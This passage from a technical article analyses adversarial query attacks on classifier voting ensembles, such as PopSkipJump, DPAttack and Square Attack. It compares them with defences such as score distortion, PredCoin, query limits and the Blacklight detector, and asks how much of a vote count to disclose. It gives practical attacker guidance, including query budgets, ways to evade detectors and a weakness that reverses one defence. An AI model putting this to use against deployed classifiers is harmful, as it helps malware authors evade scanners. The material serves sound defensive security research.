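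The same formula determines when the binary search should stop. A more precise crossing point reduces the number of probes needed later, so the search continues until another batch of queries, typically ten, would save fewer probes than it uses.

The next table adds query totals and Boundary Attack's results to the earlier test with randomly flipped MNIST labels. All figures are medians, and perturbation sizes are multiples of PopSkipJump's perturbation size when no labels are flipped.

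| Answers flipped | PopSkipJump queries | PopSkipJump perturbation | Boundary Attack perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,270 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 17,856 | 1.05 | 26 |
| 10% | 17,931 | 1.08 | 26 |

Boundary Attack failed when a few answers were wrong, even when it repeated each query three times and took the majority label. PopSkipJump needed only about a quarter more queries, but other kinds of randomness can require far more. For example, when the classifier draws its label at random according to its own probabilities, either label is about equally likely near the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say an attack may need a million queries at the highest noise levels they tested.

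Noise added to votes makes the answers less reliable near the crossing, so a search needs more queries. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) calculates how many. The leading term is $\ln n / (2h^2)$ for finding, among $n$ candidates, a point where the probability of either answer is within $h$ of 1/2. For 1,000 candidates and $h = 0.1$, this is about 345 queries, while a binary search with reliable answers needs ten.

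Estimating the boundary's direction is harder still. Suppose a two-class PATE vote is tied and a tiny probe switches one teacher's vote. The margin moves by two votes, which at a noise level of 40 raises the gaining class's chance of winning only from 50% to 51.4%. By the formula for wrong answers, the attacker then needs about 1,250 times as many probes as in a vote without noise. With larger probes that each switch 20 teachers, the attacker needs only 3.7 times as many. PopSkipJump therefore uses much larger probes than HopSkipJump, although the boundary may curve over that distance.

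### Does the noise help or hinder the attacker overall?

The noise hinders the attacker near the boundary, but away from it, the noise lets the attacker tell whether a change is helping. Suppose a small change to an input reduces the margin from 50 to 40. Without noise, the label stays the same however often the attacker queries it. With a noise level of 40, the leader's share of answers falls from 81% to 76%, and the attacker can detect that difference at two standard errors with about 500 queries for each version. A published vote count would show the change in margin with one query for each version.

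This advantage disappears when the vote is lopsided. Detecting a fall from 200 to 190 at the same noise level takes about 67,000 queries for each version. An attacker starting from an input on which nearly all the teachers agree would therefore do better to find the boundary first and use the frequencies only once the margin is at most about twice the noise level.

Experiments with other kinds of randomness suggest that it protects mainly against attackers who don't adapt to it. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) added random noise to the inputs of CIFAR-10 networks. Under SignFlip, a label-only attack that doesn't account for noise, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 20.5% to 85.5%. Under the score-based Square Attack, robust accuracy was 52.9% with 1,000 queries and no averaging, but 13.3% with 10,000 total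 queries and ten repeated answers averaged at each step. The study didn't test a label-only attack that adapts to noise, and none of its networks voted.

Nobody appears to have measured the two effects together on a voting ensemble. Wang and colleagues recovered vote counts for fixed inputs but did not alter inputs to change their labels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did alter inputs, but they attacked only single networks and used random answers only near the boundary. A direct test would attack the same ensemble with and without noise on the votes, and let the attacker use label frequencies away from the boundary as a score.

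PATE's rules would probably stop such an attack early. Its MNIST budget allows about 120 queries on close votes, while comparing two versions of one input in the example takes about 1,000. In the standard design, outside users also don't query the teachers. The owner uses the teachers' noisy votes to label public data, trains a separate "student" model on those labels and deploys only the student. Papernot and colleagues proposed this so that the privacy loss would not grow with use. An ordinary student network gives the same answer every time, so repeating a query doesn't reveal the teachers' votes, but an attacker can still use any hard-label attack on the student. The recovery attack is a threat where users can query the noisy vote directly, as some decentralised versions of PATE allow. Adversarial search becomes practical if a system that adds noise to its votes neither limits the number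 of queries nor reuses earlier answers.

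## What should a voting system disclose, and what does silence cost?

An operator who hides the vote count slows some attackers, but honest users lose the count too. Suppose again that five voters choose between two classes, and that each is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The majority is wrong on 0.86% of inputs. Someone who sees only labels can't tell which ones, but the count gives a strong hint:

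| Vote | Share of inputs | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59.0% | 0.002% |
| 4–1 | 32.9% | 0.14% |
| 3–2 | 8.1% | 10% |

About 95% of the errors occur in three-to-two votes, so a hospital could catch nearly all of them by having a person check just those votes, which are one answer in twelve. Vote margins give less warning of errors when voters share mistakes, because the voters can then agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

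Auditors also need margins because one of two equally accurate systems can have many more results that depend on a single voter. They don't need live access to check this, since the operator can give them the vote counts for a fixed set of test inputs. Those counts are of little use to an attacker, who has to choose each new input based on the last answer. The argument for keeping margins secret therefore applies to live answers to inputs that users choose.

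### Labels, rounded counts and trusted users

Returning only the label stops attacks that need a numerical score, such as Square Attack. It does nothing against hard-label attacks, or against files that an attacker prepares on an offline copy of the system, as the tests on PDFrate showed. It also prevents honest users from seeing when a vote was close and the label may be unreliable.

A rounded vote count keeps most of the exact count's usefulness. If PDFrate rounded its 1,000 votes to the nearest hundred, users could still tell a close vote from a clear one. An attacker would no longer see individual trees switch their votes, but for a file that started at 998 votes, the rounded count would still change five times before the verdict did. Each change marks a boundary that a hard-label attack can search for, much like the edge of an abstention zone.

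Rounding hides even less from an attacker who adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. In the earlier example, a change to a photograph raises each voter's error rate on noisy copies from 10% to 12%. The table shows roughly how many queries per version of the photograph an attacker needs to detect that change, assuming 25 voters who err independently.

| What the system returns besides the label | Queries per version |
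|---|---|
| Exact count | 80 |
| Count rounded to the nearest five | 115 |
| Whether the winner has at least 20 votes | 280 |
| Nothing | 4 million |

A system could also show the vote count only to trusted users. This keeps it from anonymous attackers, but a malware author can buy a subscription or steal a customer's password. It also excludes some people with a good reason to know the count, such as a bank applicant rejected by one vote, who has more use for it than the bank's staff.

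### Dashed Line Defense

Operators who want to keep returning scores can alter them to mislead attackers without changing any labels. A score-based attack typically tracks the gap between the two highest scores and keeps any change to the input that narrows it. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a 2022 defence, made the reported gap move in the opposite direction to the true gap over part of its range. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) defeated this defence with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stalls. The attack cut robust accuracy on one ImageNet network from 61.7% to 41.5%.

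Their own defence divides the true gap $L$ into intervals of length $\tau$. If $b$ is the bottom of the interval that contains $L$, the system reports one of two values:

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(L-b).$$

As the true gap shrinks within an interval, the high value falls and the low value rises. A fixed pattern of narrow bands determines which of the two the system reports, so the same input always gets the same answer.

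With the experiments' settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, the system reports a true gap of 3.1 as 0.87. If the attacker narrows the gap to 2.3, the system reports 1.11, and if they narrow it to 2.0, it reports 3.20. Both are real improvements that look like setbacks, so an ordinary attack rejects them and gets stuck.

Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a version that picks the high value at random with probability $p$. If the attack accepts only apparent improvements, starts from a gap of at least $\tau$ and changes the gap by less than $\epsilon$ at each step, its chance of success is at most $p^{\lfloor (\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$, however many queries it makes. With $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $p = 1/2$, this bound is one in 2,048.

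They tested the fixed version on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Square Attack cut the robust accuracy of an undefended WideResNet to 1.6%, but only to 72.3% with the defence. The most effective of four tactics sometimes accepted changes that looked worse, which lowered the figure to 60.9%. The same tactic left the undefended network at 58.1%, so it is a weak attack even without the defence. The defence works by making attackers switch from a good search to a bad one, and a better alternative might do much more damage.

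The definition also has a weakness that none of the four tactics exploited. Within each interval, the low values all lie below $b + h\tau$ and the high values above it, so anyone who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can tell which formula the system used and recover the true gap.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also keep the label and alter the scores, but they use the model's own gradients to do it. Let $f$ be the true gap between the two highest probabilities and $\tilde f$ the reported gap. The system looks for probabilities that solve

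$$\min \; \langle \nabla f, \nabla \tilde f \rangle \quad \text{such that the probabilities change by at most 0.5 in total.}$$

The aim is to make the slope of the reported gap point in a different direction from that of the true gap. The exact problem is circular because the slope of $\tilde f$ depends on probabilities the system has yet to choose, so the program uses the original model's slopes as an approximation. Its answers are deterministic, so averaging repeated queries doesn't remove the distortion.

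On a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 queries per image, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 87.8% to 4.2% in L2 and from 99.4% to 30.7% in L-infinity. Javeri and colleagues also tried two attacks that adapt to defences on an ImageNet network, and the better one succeeded on 30.1% of images. But the ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8% with the same type of network, so the adaptive attacks were not very demanding tests.

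The reported direction was also closer to the true one than the method's aim suggests. The two differed by about 25 to 28 degrees on average along the attack's path on CIFAR-10. For a tiny step in a random direction, the chance of mistaking progress for a setback, or the reverse, is that angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15% here. These errors accumulate over many steps.

This makes the scores worse for honest users. On average over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the system moved 29 percentage points of probability per photograph from some classes to others (a total change of 0.58). Answers also take about 15% longer to compute.

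An attacker can avoid both defences by ignoring the scores. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries, gradient confusion held two score-based attacks to success rates of 20.2% and 35.7%. DPAttack reached 97.5% using only labels on an undefended network of the same type, with the same limit and budget. Gradient confusion doesn't change any labels, so it shouldn't change DPAttack's success rate.

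### Would either defence work on a vote count?

Neither team tested a voting ensemble, and a small one has few vote counts for these methods to alter. With five voters and two classes, the winner has three, four or five votes. A fixed rule that replaces two of these counts with the same number is just rounding. If the rule gives each count a different number, an attacker can learn it by moving from a clear example towards the boundary and noting the order in which the numbers appear.

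A forest of 1,000 trees has about 500 possible winning counts, which is enough for Dashed Line Defense's bands. But an attacker who knows the settings could still recover the true count, at least approximately.

Gradient confusion has a further problem, because a vote count is flat almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient to distort. An operator could use the voters' underlying scores to decide which false count to report. With five voters, the smallest possible change, such as reporting 4–1 instead of 3–2, shifts the vote shares by 0.4 in total, close to the allowance of 0.5. With 1,000 voters, the same allowance would let the operator move 250 votes. That is enough to mislead an attacker, but it would mislead users and auditors just as badly. A rounded count is less precise but still true, so it is the better choice for anyone who relies on the number.

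### PredCoin: wrong labels on purpose

A system that returns only labels can alter only the label. *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) does this for queries that appear to be part of an attack. A small second network uses the model's three highest probabilities to detect the near-boundary probes that HopSkipJump and similar attacks use to estimate a direction. If the network flags a query as a probe, the system returns the second most likely label with probability one half. When half of the answers are wrong, they give no information about the direction, and more probes don't help.

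At 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance rose from 0.094 to 0.431 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.84 to 7.21 on ImageNet. But the second network also misclassified some ordinary inputs as probes, so accuracy fell by 1.16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.31 on ImageNet.

The loss of accuracy could be larger for a small voting ensemble. With five voters, a typical boundary point has a three-to-two vote, so the obvious rule is to toss a coin on every such vote. In the example at the start of this section, that would raise the error rate from 0.86% to 4.1%. Abstaining on those votes would instead lower the error rate, and users would at least know that they had no answer.

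Guo and colleagues found that the coin toss stopped working when an attacker sent each query five or more times. They proposed a fixed rule that switches the label according to the last digit of a number computed inside the network. The same input then always gets the same answer, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The rule worked in most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy slightly more than the coin toss did.

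Later work also argues against random answers. In the same year, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that randomised defences do little against an attack designed to handle noise, and they listed sets of classifiers among its possible targets. Both of the 2026 score defences give fixed answers. Fu and colleagues rejected a random version of theirs because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear. If the two values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, although their formula gives five. PredCoin was also never tested against RayS, which doesn't estimate a gradient and so gives PredCoin nothing to disrupt.

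### Stored answers and query limits

A system that uses randomness can store its first answer to each input and return it whenever the input comes back. An attacker then can't recover a hidden vote count by sending the same input thousands of times. Honest users get consistent answers with no loss of accuracy, but the operator has to keep some record of what people submit. Storing answers doesn't change what a deterministic ensemble returns, and it doesn't stop a search that sends a new input each time, as hard-label attacks mostly do.

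A query limit affects any attack that learns from answers, but it may have to be extremely low. Using a version of DPAttack with a setting fixed in advance, Liu and colleagues achieved success rates of 20.5% with five queries per image and 37% with ten on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. Few services could restrict each customer to so few queries. Limits are more useful when the voters are already hard to fool.

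Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers control many accounts and internet addresses and can continue an attack from one to the next. A security firm that scans thousands of files a day under its own name would reach a per-account limit long before such an attacker did.

### Spotting runs of similar queries

Blacklight detects attacks by looking for similar queries rather than counting queries per account. An attacker searching for a small perturbation has to submit many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight turns small pieces of each image into hashes, short codes that don't reveal the original, and keeps a few of them as a fingerprint. It compares each new fingerprint with those of earlier queries from every account and raises an alarm if too many hashes match. The operator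 clears the stored fingerprints periodically, for example every day or two.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks that normally take thousands of queries. It detected most of them within two to six queries and Boundary Attack within 40 on average. When the system rejected every query that raised an alarm, no attack succeeded. An earlier detector, which reset itself after each alarm, let 78% to 100% of attacks succeed.

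Some honest users send similar images, such as frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) measured how often this causes false alarms, using 100 sequences of each type with 50 images per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged in the ImageNet test.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
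|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight to avoid false alarms made it miss more than half of the attacks. Lee and colleagues avoid this trade-off by adding a second check, which uses probabilities the operator can keep private. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift. The probabilities for camera stills vary without drifting, and a standard statistical test can distinguish the two. They might also drift when a camera films nightfall, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

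A voting system could help protect its users by running the same test on its vote counts, even if it keeps those counts private. This would probably need many voters, because with only five, the count may not change for dozens of queries.

Similarity detection can fail. In a 2026 test by Liu and colleagues with 100 queries per image, the similarity detector Blacklight caught HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time. It never detected an adapted version of DPAttack, which fooled the network on 43% of images. Lee and colleagues' detector stopped a different evasive attack for 50,000 queries, but they didn't test it against DPAttack. No similarity detector can catch an attacker who prepares the input offline and submits it once.

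### When withholding the count makes a difference

Hiding the vote count protects a system only if an attacker can make enough queries to succeed with the count but not without it. In the five-voter version of the noisy-photograph example, comparing two versions of the photograph takes about 780 queries with the count and 5,400 with labels alone. Hiding the count therefore prevents the comparison if the system allows 1,000 queries. It makes no difference at a limit of 100, which is too low even with the count, or at 10,000, which is enough without it.

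This range grows with the number of voters. For 25 voters, the same comparison takes about 160 queries if the attacker sees the vote count and more than eight million if not. But an attacker who sees only labels can skip that comparison and search along the decision boundary instead. EvadeHC needed a few hundred label-only queries for most files. If the query limit is in the thousands, hiding the count gives little protection against such an attack, whatever the number of voters.

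The case for publishing the count is fairly strong for a small ensemble. The count from three or five voters seldom changes under tiny probes, as the staircase argument showed, and it clearly warns users when a vote is close. When an ensemble has hundreds of voters and strangers can query it, the exact count helps an attacker much more, while users gain little from seeing "612 to 388" instead of "fairly close". In that case, the operator can publish a rounded count or a simple warning on close votes, and give auditors exact counts for fixed test inputs.

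Who may query a voting system matters as much as how many queries they may send. Malware authors and their targets use the same public scanner page, so anything it discloses is available to both groups. Only named staff can query a hospital's ensemble. Few of them have any reason to tamper with a scan, and they need to know when the vote was close. The hospital's main concern is privacy, because a vote count can reveal something about the patient, as the census experiment showed with PhDs. Showing the count only to staff who may already read the patient's record would remove most of that risk.
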